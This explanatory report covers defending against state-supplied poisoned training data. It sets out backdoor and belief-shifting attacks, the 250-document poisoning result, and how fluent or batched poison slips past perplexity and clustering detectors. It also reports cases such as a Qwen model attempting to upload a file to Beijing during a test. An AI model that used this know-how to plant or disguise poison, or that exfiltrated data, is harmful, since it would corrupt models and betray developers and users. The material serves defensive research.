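# Automated screening of contributed training data against state-level poisoning

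## Poisoned training data and the check on delivery

Data poisoning means deliberately placing documents in an AI model's training data so that the trained model acquires a behaviour its developers do not want. When several states supply text to train one shared model, each delivers a contributed corpus, which might include its court records, newspapers and school books. The laboratory training the model has to decide how far to trust each corpus. Nobody there can read millions of documents in dozens of languages, so a program has to score each document for signs of tampering first, and people read only the ones it flags.

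### How training text shapes a model

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Over hundreds of billions of tokens, the model learns grammar and facts, along with whatever opinions and errors the text contains. Developers do not write any of this in by hand. Poisoning exploits the fact that the procedure treats every document alike, whatever its writer intended.

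Fine-tuning comes after pretraining and uses much less text. The model learns from sample requests paired with good answers how to respond as an assistant, including which requests to refuse. Post-training covers everything after pretraining, including fine-tuning. A state that contributes a large body of national text mostly affects pretraining, and a result from one stage does not necessarily apply to the other.

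*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, uses "poisoning" to cover tampering with training data, with finished models, and with the reference sources that models look things up in. A check on delivered text can help only against poisoned training data.

Poisoners usually have one of three aims. The most studied is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. For example, a model might answer every question normally, except that it replies in rhyme whenever the user mentions a certain fictional lighthouse. Ordinary testing would miss this because no tester has a reason to mention the lighthouse.

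Poisoned data can shift a model's beliefs or preferences without a trigger. Suppose a few thousand travel articles praise the pears of one valley and leave out those of the next. A model trained on them may recommend the first valley to everyone who asks about fruit, even though each article is well written and perhaps true. This is hard to screen for because the fault lies in the selection of articles, and no single document need look odd.

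The remaining aim is to make the model worse at something. A harmless example would be a batch of recipes with grams and ounces swapped, which would make the model useless for cooking. Researchers can measure general damage of this kind by perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. For *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), researchers trained models of four sizes on data mixed with gibberish or misplaced French, then compared their perplexity on clean text with that of models trained without the added text.

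### From delivery to decision

An ingestion check is a test that the laboratory runs on delivered data before using any of it. The laboratory keeps the new corpus separate from the rest of the training data. A detector then gives each document an anomaly score, which measures how unusual the document is compared with some reference. The reference may be a separate body of text that the laboratory assumes is clean (the reference corpus) or a set of similar documents, such as all the legal texts in one language from the same contributor (the comparison group). The laboratory sets a threshold, and the detector flags every document that scores above it.

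The main families of detector differ in what they score:

- Perplexity filters score how badly a language model predicts the text.
- Embedding clustering turns each document into a list of numbers, its embedding, and looks at which documents lie close together or far apart.
- Spectral methods look for a subgroup that stands out along the direction in which such numbers vary most.
- Duplicate-pattern detectors count shared wording.

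A detector's true-positive rate is the share of poisoned documents it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean documents it flags. If a delivery of one million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, a detector with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% catches 200 of them and misses 50. It also flags about 10,000 clean documents, so roughly 98% of the documents it flags are clean. A stricter threshold for flagging would reduce the number of flagged documents but miss more of the poisoned ones.

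The laboratory's next step depends on those numbers. It can remove everything flagged and train on the rest, which in this example discards 1% of the clean text. It can send the pile to human reviewers, if it has reviewers who read the language. Or it can reject the whole delivery, but that amounts to accusing a partner state and would need far better evidence than a pile that is 98% clean.

At least one developer already screens training text with a particular state in mind. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian-language web data by topic for the multilingual model TildeOpen. The developers reason that Russian law suppresses dissent on subjects such as the war in Ukraine and gay rights, so the text that remains online gives the official view because of the law, not because Russians all agree. An anomaly score would be little use here, because the official view is the usual one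 in Russian-language text on these subjects, and a detector looking for outliers might well flag the dissenting text.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers running earlier pretraining experiments assumed that an attacker needs to poison a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. If that were right, large models would be fairly safe, because 0.1% of a very large corpus is a lot of text to smuggle in. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

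The researchers pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each set and repeated every combination three times, producing 72 models.

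The planted behaviour was low-stakes, in that the model should produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. The team measured this on 300 test prompts by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, while the attack failed at every size with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest.

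Experiments that needed less compute tested whether the pattern was limited to gibberish. The researchers resumed training Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, with the percentage mattering little. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a pace that differed between runs in ways the team could not explain. Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present, and raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack success rate, the share of triggered test prompts on which the planted behaviour appears.

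Souly and colleagues note that they studied a narrow set of simple behaviours, and that more complex ones may need more data. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic post-training. Anthropic adds, in its account of the work, that nobody knows how far the trend holds beyond 13 billion parameters. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) partly answered the post-training question in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They found that a pretraining backdoor outlasted clean post-training in models of up to 4 billion parameters. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, the largest model showed the planted behaviour at least once in 32 tries on about 92% of test prompts.

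The result is also of limited use for judging screening, because the team put its poison straight into the training data and left filtering to future work. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) notes that a small number of poisoned documents is enough only if they survive curation. The gibberish in the team's documents is about the easiest thing for a perplexity filter to detect.

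### Why a count is worse news than a percentage

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If clean documents were the same length, a corpus of 260 billion tokens would hold about 155 million documents. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the corpus would have to supply about 155,000 documents, and a random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten of them. If the corpus held only 250 poisoned documents, the same sample would have less than a 2% chance of containing even one, so spot checks would no longer work.

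A larger corpus also means more false alarms for each poisoned document caught. In the million-document example, the detector flagged about 50 clean documents for every poisoned one it caught. With the same 250 poisoned documents among 155 million, it would flag about 7,700. The ratio rises because the number of poisoned documents stays fixed while the number of clean ones grows. If poisoned documents were a fixed percentage of the corpus, the ratio would stay the same.

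Even a small contributor could also supply enough poisoned data to do harm. A state supplying 0.05% of 155 million documents would send more than 77,000, far more than the 250 needed for poisoning. If poisoning instead required 0.1% of all the data, that state could do no harm by itself, even if every document it sent were poisoned. The laboratory therefore has to screen the smallest delivery as strictly as the largest.

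An attacker can overcome a mediocre filter by sending more poisoned documents. Since 250 documents succeeded and 100 failed, a filter facing 250 would have to remove just over 60% to bring the count below 100. If the attacker sent 2,500, it would have to remove over 96%. Even 100 is not a safety limit, because the figure comes from one simple behaviour. Sending more does make the poison easier to detect, particularly for detectors that look for groups of similar documents.

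Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents first and the defender can inspect them afterwards. This holds for contributed corpora. Anthropic also points out that the attacker's main obstacle was always getting any chosen document into a company's training data, rather than the number of documents needed. This offers no reassurance about contributed corpora, because a state that has been invited to deliver text has already overcome that obstacle.

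### What a state brings to the task

"State-level" can mean almost anything, so it helps to borrow a scale. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, sorted attackers into five levels of "operational capacity" for a study of how to protect AI models from theft, and Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reuse the levels for the theft of research ideas. The bottom level is one person with some security experience, several days and up to $1,000. The top two are the ones that fit states:

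| Level | People | Time | Budget for one operation | Who |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC4 | about 100, from several professions | a year | up to $10 million | many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | about 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | years | up to $1 billion | the few highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

The most capable states can run more than 100 operations a year at the OC4 level. RAND wrote the scale for theft, not poisoning, but the budgets are still informative. Spread over 250 documents, the resources of one OC4 operation come to $40,000 and several months of one person's time per document. The documents in the Souly experiment averaged perhaps 1,300 words. A state could have native speakers write every one by hand, have specialists correct them, and throw away any that looked strange. The remaining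 documents would show none of the signs of haste or clumsy translation that some detectors rely on.

RAND's scale does not account for the contributor's access. Its middle level, OC3, groups criminal groups with insiders, who have little money but can reach sensitive material. A contributing state has the money of the upper levels and something close to an insider's position. It legitimately controls an entire corpus, so it chooses which documents go in and can spread poison across genres and years. It may also be the only supplier of text in its language, which would leave the laboratory with little of its own to compare the delivery with.

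States with an AI industry also have their own language models, which can both write text and score it. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes China as one of the few countries outside the United States able to build foundation models. The cleaning pipelines behind FineWeb, a widely used collection of web text, are fully reproducible, as Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) note in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, so an adversary can run its documents through a copy of the filters before delivering them. An attacker who knows the detectors and shapes the poison to pass them is called an adaptive adversary, and it is prudent to assume that any state is one.

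### State text already in training data

There is good evidence that large amounts of text from governments reach training data. Li and colleagues searched FineWeb for the websites of state media and found 118 million articles from 136 countries. State media accounted for only 0.19% of English pages in 2025. Among English state media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, though the last steep rise came mostly because independent broadcasters blocked web crawlers. State media supply a larger share of pages in smaller languages, including 17.8% in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian, and more than half of those state media pages come from controlled outlets. A laboratory that used web text in these languages as its reference corpus would be comparing a state's delivery partly with text from state media.

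*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest look at effects. It compared a public training set with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Some 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of the set's Chinese-language part, shared long passages with those articles. Among documents naming political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a blocklist of official domains would miss most of them. The team then further pretrained an open model, Llama 2 13B, on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers to Chinese-language questions about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. Waight and colleagues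 believe the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional, so it is not poison by the definition used here, but it shows that poison aimed at beliefs could work.

The Pravda network looks more deliberate. It is a set of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material, much of it machine-translated, and it has targeted more than eighty countries and regions, according to *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted about 150 sites and 3.6 million articles in 2024, and found that chatbots repeated the network's narratives about a third of the time. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* attributes this repetition to training data. That explanation is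 doubtful, because many chatbots also search the web when they answer, and DFRLab treats NewsGuard's findings as evidence about search.

The best evidence on training data itself is DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of Common Crawl, the public web archive from which many developers draw their text. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab judges that the Pravda network is almost certainly meant to shape what models say. Whether it has done so through training is unknown, because the model DFRLab tested, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on data that ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed. That model could complete an article by the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word. It could not do so for Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly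 10,000 Doppelgänger pages, so a model evidently does not learn everything in the archive well enough to reproduce it. DFRLab also cites the 250-document result as evidence that so few pages can compromise a model's answers in general, but that result showed only a backdoor that produces gibberish.

No one has publicly proved that a state planted a backdoor in a frontier model. As of August 2026, no case had been documented even in a major Chinese model, according to Viola Zhou's reporting for Rest of World, relayed by Shopifreaks in *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026). In June 2026, *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, recorded an allegation that Chinese models write less secure code for American users, which could have causes other than sabotage.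 In October, the Canadian company Cohere announced that a model from Alibaba's Qwen family had tried to send a file to Beijing during a test (Constantin, *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, 2026). The file was a placeholder, and the behaviour appeared in fewer than one call in 100,000. Cohere could not tell whether it was deliberate, and outside researchers thought a quirk of training more likely, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026).

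Both suspicions concern models that Chinese companies built themselves, rather than a state secretly poisoning a model that someone else is training. The lack of a proven case is also weak evidence that none exists, because a good backdoor doesn't change a model's ordinary behaviour. Developers can test a detector on plenty of real state propaganda, but they have no captured example of a state's backdoor, so they have to use backdoors that researchers made.

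## Perplexity filters: flagging text that a language model finds unlikely

A perplexity filter is the simplest detector to run on a delivered corpus. A language model, here called the scoring model, assigns each token in a document a probability given the tokens before it. The filter combines these probabilities into a single anomaly score. The method assumes that tampering makes text read oddly, which is true of only some poison.

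### From probabilities to a score

Take a document of n tokens, and let p₁ be the probability that the scoring model gave the first token, p₂ the second, and so on. Then:

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been picking among 20 equally likely tokens. The lowest possible score is 1, for text that the model predicted with certainty.

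Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2. Their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 1.61, which average 1.50, so the perplexity is exp(1.50), or about 4.5. A fifth token with a probability of one in a million has a negative logarithm of 13.8, so adding it raises the average to 3.96 and the perplexity to about 52.5.

The jump is large because the text is short. In a 500-token document with a perplexity of 20, the same token raises the score by about 2%, to 20.4. Clean documents differ from one another by far more than that. A filter that scores whole documents will therefore miss a single strange word in a page of ordinary prose, and a backdoor's trigger may be only one word long.

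### Four versions of the filter

*CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) used perplexity to find well-written text in Common Crawl. For each of 48 languages, the team trained a small n-gram model on Wikipedia. These models estimated the probability of each token from the four tokens before it, using counts of sequences in the training text. Such models are crude but fast enough to score billions of web pages. The team then split each language's documents into three equal groups by perplexity. Journalism and other well-written text had the lowest perplexity, while lists of keywords had high perplexity. Blog comments in a spoken style and specialist forums also fell in the highest-perplexity third, because their vocabulary is unlike Wikipedia's. Wenzek and colleagues thought some of this text could be useful, so they deleted nothing based on its score. *CCMatrix* (2019), which used their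 pipeline to collect translated sentences, kept only low-perplexity documents.

CCNet's score measures how closely text resembles Wikipedia, so a contributed corpus can score well or badly for reasons unrelated to tampering. Court records may score badly because they are full of terms that an encyclopaedia rarely uses. Scripted state news is journalism, so it would probably rank near the top.

A large language model can replace the n-gram model. It takes account of everything earlier in the document, so it can give a low probability to a sentence that is grammatical but out of place. Security researchers have used this kind of scoring to detect attacks on finished models, such as prompts with meaningless strings attached. Scoring text with a large model takes much more computation than counting n-grams. By the usual rules of thumb, scoring 260 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model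 takes about a fifth of the computation needed to train a 13-billion-parameter model on the same tokens. A laboratory could probably spare that much computation for a contributed corpus, which is only part of the training data.

The other two versions try to catch short oddities in long documents. *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) aims to protect people using a model that might already contain a backdoor by cleaning the text they submit. It deletes each word in turn, recalculates the sentence's perplexity, and treats a large fall as a sign that the word did not belong. Deleting the last token lowers the perplexity by 48 in the five-token example but by only 0.4 in the 500-token document, so the method suits short texts. It is also slow on long texts because it rescores the text for every word.

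Qi and colleagues tested ONION on sentences from film reviews, using GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to score the words. ONION removed the trigger word from 76% of the poisoned sentences, and the attack success rate on those fell from 100% to 18%. Only 56% of the words it removed from poisoned sentences were triggers, and most of the others were rare but harmless words. It also removed at least one word from 29% of the clean sentences. This did little harm in ONION's intended use, because a classifier can usually still label a film review correctly with a word missing. But a laboratory that flagged every text containing a word ONION would remove would have a false-positive rate of 29% on single sentences, and a higher one on whole documents.

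Scoring a text in chunks is a compromise between scoring single words and scoring the whole document. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGuard, a system designed to protect retrieval databases, which are collections of documents that an AI system searches while answering a question. Poison in these databases affects a model only after it has been trained. RAGuard splits each text in two and scores the halves separately, because poisoned texts often change in fluency partway through. It flags a text if the gap between the two scores is unusually large in either direction, or if the higher of the two scores is unusually high. It sets each cut-off at the most extreme 2.5% of values from 1,000 texts sampled from the database.

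Cheng and colleagues compared RAGuard with a filter that scores whole texts and one that scores a text in windows. The figures below are for PoisonedRAG, the attack they considered most effective, on two collections of questions and answers:

| Method | Natural Questions: poisoned texts flagged | Natural Questions: clean texts flagged | HotpotQA: poisoned texts flagged | HotpotQA: clean texts flagged |
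|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 59% | 70% | 41% | 70% |
| Windows | 71% | 20% | 73% | 19% |
| RAGuard | 96% | 3% | 94% | 10% |

On both collections, the whole-text filter flagged a larger share of the clean texts than of the poisoned ones. This may be partly due to how the researchers set up the test, because the same filter flagged only about 20% of clean texts when no poison was present. Still, scoring smaller pieces clearly helped.

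RAGuard's reported figures overstate how well it would work on training data. Part of its performance comes from flagging texts that are suspiciously similar to the user's question, and a training corpus has no such question. That leaves its two perplexity tests, whose cut-offs are set so that they would flag between 5% and 7.5% of clean texts. A delivery of one million clean documents would therefore produce at least 50,000 false alarms.

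Scoring text in smaller chunks makes the filter more sensitive to a single unlikely token. Adding a one-in-a-million token to a 20-token window with a perplexity of 20 raises the window's perplexity to about 33. But smaller chunks also create more chances for false alarms. A 1,000-token document contains 50 such windows, so if one clean window in a thousand crosses the threshold, about 5% of clean documents of that length will contain at least one that does.

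### What the filter catches

None of these four versions was built to find tampering in a training corpus, and there are few tests on pretraining data. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) report one in *Winter Soldier*. They planted secret responses in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters during pretraining, to give dataset owners a way to prove that a developer had trained on their data. Poison made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. The poisoned documents were jumbles of words, which the team did not try to disguise.

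Bouaziz and colleagues scored the poison with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters. They reported an average perplexity of 8.6 and a minimum of 6.2, and concluded that a filter could easily remove it. But a perplexity of 8.6 is typical of fluent prose, which a filter would not easily catch, and no jumble of words should score that low. The reported figures are probably average negative log probabilities, without the exponential. If so, the average perplexity is about 5,400 and the minimum nearly 500, as expected for such text. Cheng and colleagues also leave the exponential out of their published formula for perplexity. A laboratory that copies a threshold from a paper should check which definition the paper uses, because a cut-off of 10 means a perplexity of 10 under one definition and about 22,000 under the other.

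If the figures are logarithms, the team's conclusion is reasonable, but they gave no scores for clean documents, so the false-positive rate is unknown. A perplexity in the thousands is unusual for ordinary prose, but it may not be unusual in a national archive, where tables, lists of names and badly scanned pages can also have high perplexity. The team also ran the poison through a text-quality classifier, which rated all of it low.

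A perplexity filter that catches only unreadable poison is still worth running, because it would force an attacker to write readable documents and would also remove accidental rubbish.

### Poison that reads well

The filter starts to fail when the added text is ordinary language. *RAP* (2021) explains that inserting a natural sentence into a text hardly changes the text's perplexity, so ONION cannot find the sentence. When Qi and colleagues used ONION to defend a classifier based on the language model BERT, it cut the success rate of rare-word triggers by 60 percentage points, but that of a fixed-sentence trigger by only 24. They concede that it defends poorly against sentences written to fit their context and against triggers that consist of a substituted word or a sentence structure.

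Poisoned text that contains no trigger can have lower perplexity than the benign data around it. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) studied biased answers in fine-tuning data, such as a summary of a product review that ends by recommending a particular shop. With 25 such examples, 0.25% of the fine-tuning set, the model gave biased answers 69% of the time on the targeted task. The researchers then measured the perplexity of the training answers with Google's Gemma2-27B. The biased answers averaged 7.8, compared with 14.1 for the benign ones. A filter that discarded the answers with the highest perplexity would have removed mostly benign ones, increasing the poison's share of the remaining data.

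This is not very surprising, because a language model wrote the biased answers, and models tend to give high probabilities to text from other models. Human-written poison would probably score closer to the average for honest text, but that would hardly help, because the filter only works if poison scores higher than honest text.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, measured the overlap more carefully, though for retrieval databases. Their poisoned documents were fluent texts that led a system to give vague, useless answers. They summarised the filter's performance by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It is also the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect filter has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

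With Llama-2-7B as the scoring model, the AUC was 0.548 on Natural Questions, barely better than guessing. On HotpotQA it was 0.760, but any practical threshold still flagged many clean documents. On FiQA, a finance question-and-answer collection, it was 0.197, meaning that the clean document had higher perplexity than the poisoned one in about four pairs out of five. A likely reason is that FiQA's clean passages come from loosely written online discussions. CCNet's model also assigned high perplexity to spoken-style text. Whether a fluent document looks suspicious therefore depends heavily on how well the rest of the collection is written.

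A stronger scoring model would not obviously help, because it would also be better at predicting well-written poison. Chaudhari and colleagues used a scoring model about four times as large as the one Zhang and colleagues used, and it still rated the poison as more fluent than the honest data. Stronger models could detect contradictions and false claims in a document, but perplexity is a poor way to use that ability because it averages all of the model's signals into one measure of how predictable the wording is.

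### Flagging text that is too predictable

If poison can score too low as well as too high, a filter can use a second threshold to flag unusually predictable text. Repetition is another reason to add one, since *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that repetitive malicious text scored below clean documents. A large model can predict the second copy of a passage almost perfectly from the first, however strange the passage is. CCNet's n-gram models do not have this weakness because they use only the last four tokens and fixed counts, so a repeated passage gets about the same score each time.

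Cheng and colleagues chose not to flag low scores for either half of a text because they considered low perplexity characteristic of benign text. The FiQA result shows that this is unsafe. Flagging low scores instead of high ones would have raised the AUC on FiQA from 0.197 to 0.803, but lowered it on HotpotQA from 0.760 to 0.240. A laboratory doesn't know in advance whether poisoned text will score high or low, so it would have to check for both.

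The harm from removing low-perplexity text depends on which honest documents are removed with it. In a state's delivery, these would include statutes built from standard clauses, court judgments that repeat the same formulas, treaties, official forms and weather bulletins. They would also include famous texts, such as a constitution or a scripture, which may have appeared so often in the scoring model's training data that it can reproduce them almost word for word. A laboratory might be glad to lose some of the forms, but it may have invited the state to contribute because it wanted the statutes and judgments.

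Raising the lower perplexity threshold to catch more fluent poison also removes more good prose, the text most useful for training. When Wenzek and colleagues trained word representations on each third of the English data, those from the lowest-perplexity third scored 77.9% on a test of analogies, against 62.0% for those from the highest.

Even with two thresholds, a filter catches only poison with extreme scores. If each threshold flags 1% of clean documents, a delivery of one million produces 20,000 false alarms, and poison with an average score still passes. The biased answers in Chaudhari and colleagues' experiment had a perplexity of 7.8, about half the honest answers' average of 14.1. A score of 7.8 is suspicious only if few honest answers score that low, and the average doesn't show how many do.

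### Languages the scoring model knows poorly

All these problems get worse in languages for which the scoring model had little training text. The model assigns low probabilities to nearly all sentences in such a language, so normal and strange sentences get more similar scores. Regional spellings, borrowed words and older styles of writing can then score as poorly as tampered text.

CCNet trained its English model on about 45 times as much text as its Gujarati model. Scores clustered tightly in some languages and spread out in others. Wenzek and colleagues suspected that this reflected the size of each Wikipedia rather than the quality of the web pages, so they set a separate threshold for each language. This controls how many documents the filter flags, but it can't make a weak model rank them correctly. The team had no scoring model for 126 of the 174 languages in its collection. It also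 found that a larger kind of model pretrained on the small Urdu Wikipedia did about as well on a test of language understanding as one with no pretraining.

Today's large models cover many more languages, but their perplexity scores are not comparable between languages, or between a document that mixes two scripts and one that does not. Perplexity is an average per token, and a model designed mainly around English may break a word in another script into many small pieces. Suppose a word has a probability of one in a thousand. As a single token, it has a perplexity of 1,000. If the model splits it into three pieces, its perplexity is 10, although the word is just as unlikely. CCNet avoided part of this problem by building a separate tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, for each language.

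In a small language, the contributing state may also have influenced which text the scoring model rates as likely. State media supply a large share of the web pages in some of these languages, such as Uyghur, so a scoring model trained on web text has already learned some of the official phrasing and would assign low perplexity to more of it.

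## Embedding clustering: flagging documents that sit apart or too close together

Clustering methods compare documents with one another, whereas a perplexity filter scores each document by itself and cannot show that 200 well-written articles all make the same point. Clustering can catch fluent poisoned documents if their subject is unusual or if they arrive as a batch of similar texts, but it does not measure whether a document is true.

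### From documents to distances

The laboratory runs an embedding model, a neural network whose embeddings are lists of several hundred numbers, on every document in the delivery. It usually splits long documents into passages first, because these models accept only a limited length. It then needs a measure of how alike two lists are. The usual choice is cosine similarity, which treats the lists a and b as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

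cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. Two arrows pointing the same way have a similarity of 1, and two at right angles have a similarity of 0. Some researchers report distances instead. If every arrow has length 1, the straight-line distance between two tips is √(2 − 2cos), where cos is the similarity, so a similarity of 0.98 corresponds to a distance of 0.2 and a similarity of 0.5 to a distance of 1.

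Once it has the distances, the laboratory can group the documents with a clustering algorithm or rank them, for example by distance from the centre of their comparison group. It then flags whatever falls beyond its threshold.

### Too far and too close

A document that lies far from everything else is an outlier. Gibberish tends to produce outliers, and so does poison on a subject the rest of the corpus rarely covers. An unusually tight group suggests many versions of one message. A hundred articles praising the pears of one valley might all be fluent and on an ordinary subject, yet lie much closer together than a hundred honest articles about fruit.

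A detector for one of these signals can give misleading results for the other. Many outlier scores use the distance to a document's nearest neighbours. A poisoned document in a tight batch has very close neighbours, so such a score ranks it among the most normal documents in the corpus. The laboratory therefore has to test for both signals. Even then, a few poisoned documents on ordinary subjects, each different from the others, would produce neither.

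### Three ways to look for them

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) presented a method for classifiers, models that give each input a label. An attacker might add pictures of stickered stop signs to the training data, labelled as speed-limit signs. The trained model gives stickered stop signs the same label as real speed-limit signs, but for a different reason, and the difference should show in its activations, the numbers its internal layers compute.

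To use the method, a developer trains a model on the suspect data and records the last hidden layer's activations for every training example. The developer separates the examples by label, compresses each list of activations to fewer numbers, and uses k-means clustering to split each label's examples into two groups. K-means places two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats until the groups stop changing. In tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the poison landed in a different cluster from the honest data more than 99% of the time.

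K-means produces two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so the developer needs a further test. Chen and colleagues offer three:

- Compare the sizes. Clean data tended to split roughly in half, while poisoned data split into a large cluster and a small one.
- Compute the silhouette score, which is high when examples lie much closer to their own cluster than to the other one. They suggest treating a label as suspicious above about 0.10 to 0.15.
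- Retrain the model without one cluster and have it classify the removed examples. Honest examples should mostly get their original label back.

This transfers poorly to a contributed corpus, because pretraining text has no labels and the laboratory would have to train on the delivery before checking it. The laboratory could instead cluster ordinary embeddings within a comparison group, but k-means would probably split a million legal texts into two clusters by court or period, with a batch of 250 poisoned texts (0.025% of the total) somewhere inside one of them. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that even with labelled images, poisoned and clean examples do not separate well when the trigger is a single pixel.

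An isolation forest detects outliers without labels. It picks one number in the embedding at random, splits the documents at a random value of that number, and repeats this on each part until every document is alone. Outliers end up alone sooner. Suppose nine documents have values between 0 and 1 and a tenth has the value 10. A random cut between 0 and 10 separates the tenth from the rest nine times out of ten. The program builds many of these random trees and gives high anomaly scores to documents that need few cuts on average. A tight batch of poisoned documents needs many cuts to separate, so its members can get low scores.

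A comparison with a clean reference corpus is better suited to finding batches. For each document, the laboratory finds the nearest neighbours in the delivery and the nearest neighbours in the reference corpus, then divides the average distance in the reference by the average distance in the delivery. Take an invented example with three neighbours. A poisoned article's nearest neighbours in the delivery are at distances of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, which average 0.10. In the reference corpus they are at 0.38, 0.40 and 0.42, which average 0.40. The ratio is 4. Other documents in the same delivery might come out like this:

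| Document | Average distance in the delivery | Average distance in the reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary court judgment | 0.32 | 0.34 | 1.1 |
| Poisoned article from a batch | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| Single page of gibberish | 0.90 | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| Honest report of a village election, carried by several local papers | 0.12 | 0.42 | 3.5 |

The ratio flags the poisoned batch but not the gibberish, which can be detected only from the distances themselves. It also nearly flags the village election document, because local news is common in the delivery and absent from the reference.

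The two collections should be about the same size, because any document will have closer neighbours in a larger one. Shrinking the delivery to match a small reference corpus would weaken the test. If 250 of a million documents were poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 would contain only two or three of them, too few to form a batch.

### Tight clusters in retrieval databases

The best evidence that poisoned documents cluster together comes from retrieval databases. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector based on the fact that attackers usually plant several documents aimed at the same question, so that the system retrieves enough of them to change its answer. The detector links each document to the ten most similar ones, keeps only the links whose similarity is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average link, and flags every document in a group of three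 or more that all have links to one another. Without the similarity cutoff, it flagged over 99% of the clean documents in both collections where the researchers tested this.

Across six collections and nine attacks, CleanBase flagged about 1.9% of clean documents on average. It missed between 0% and 34% of poisoned documents, depending on the attack. On HotpotQA, removing the flagged documents cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 97% to 6%.

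These averages understate how much trouble false alarms would cause a laboratory. The Natural Questions collection has 2.68 million clean documents, so a false-positive rate of 1.8% means about 48,000 false alarms. The detector caught roughly 450 of 500 poisoned documents from one version of PoisonedRAG, so about 99% of the documents it flagged were clean. Deleting them all barely affected the retrieval system, because other documents held the same information. But a national archive may have only one copy of a judgment or a local history, and deleting that copy could lose the information.

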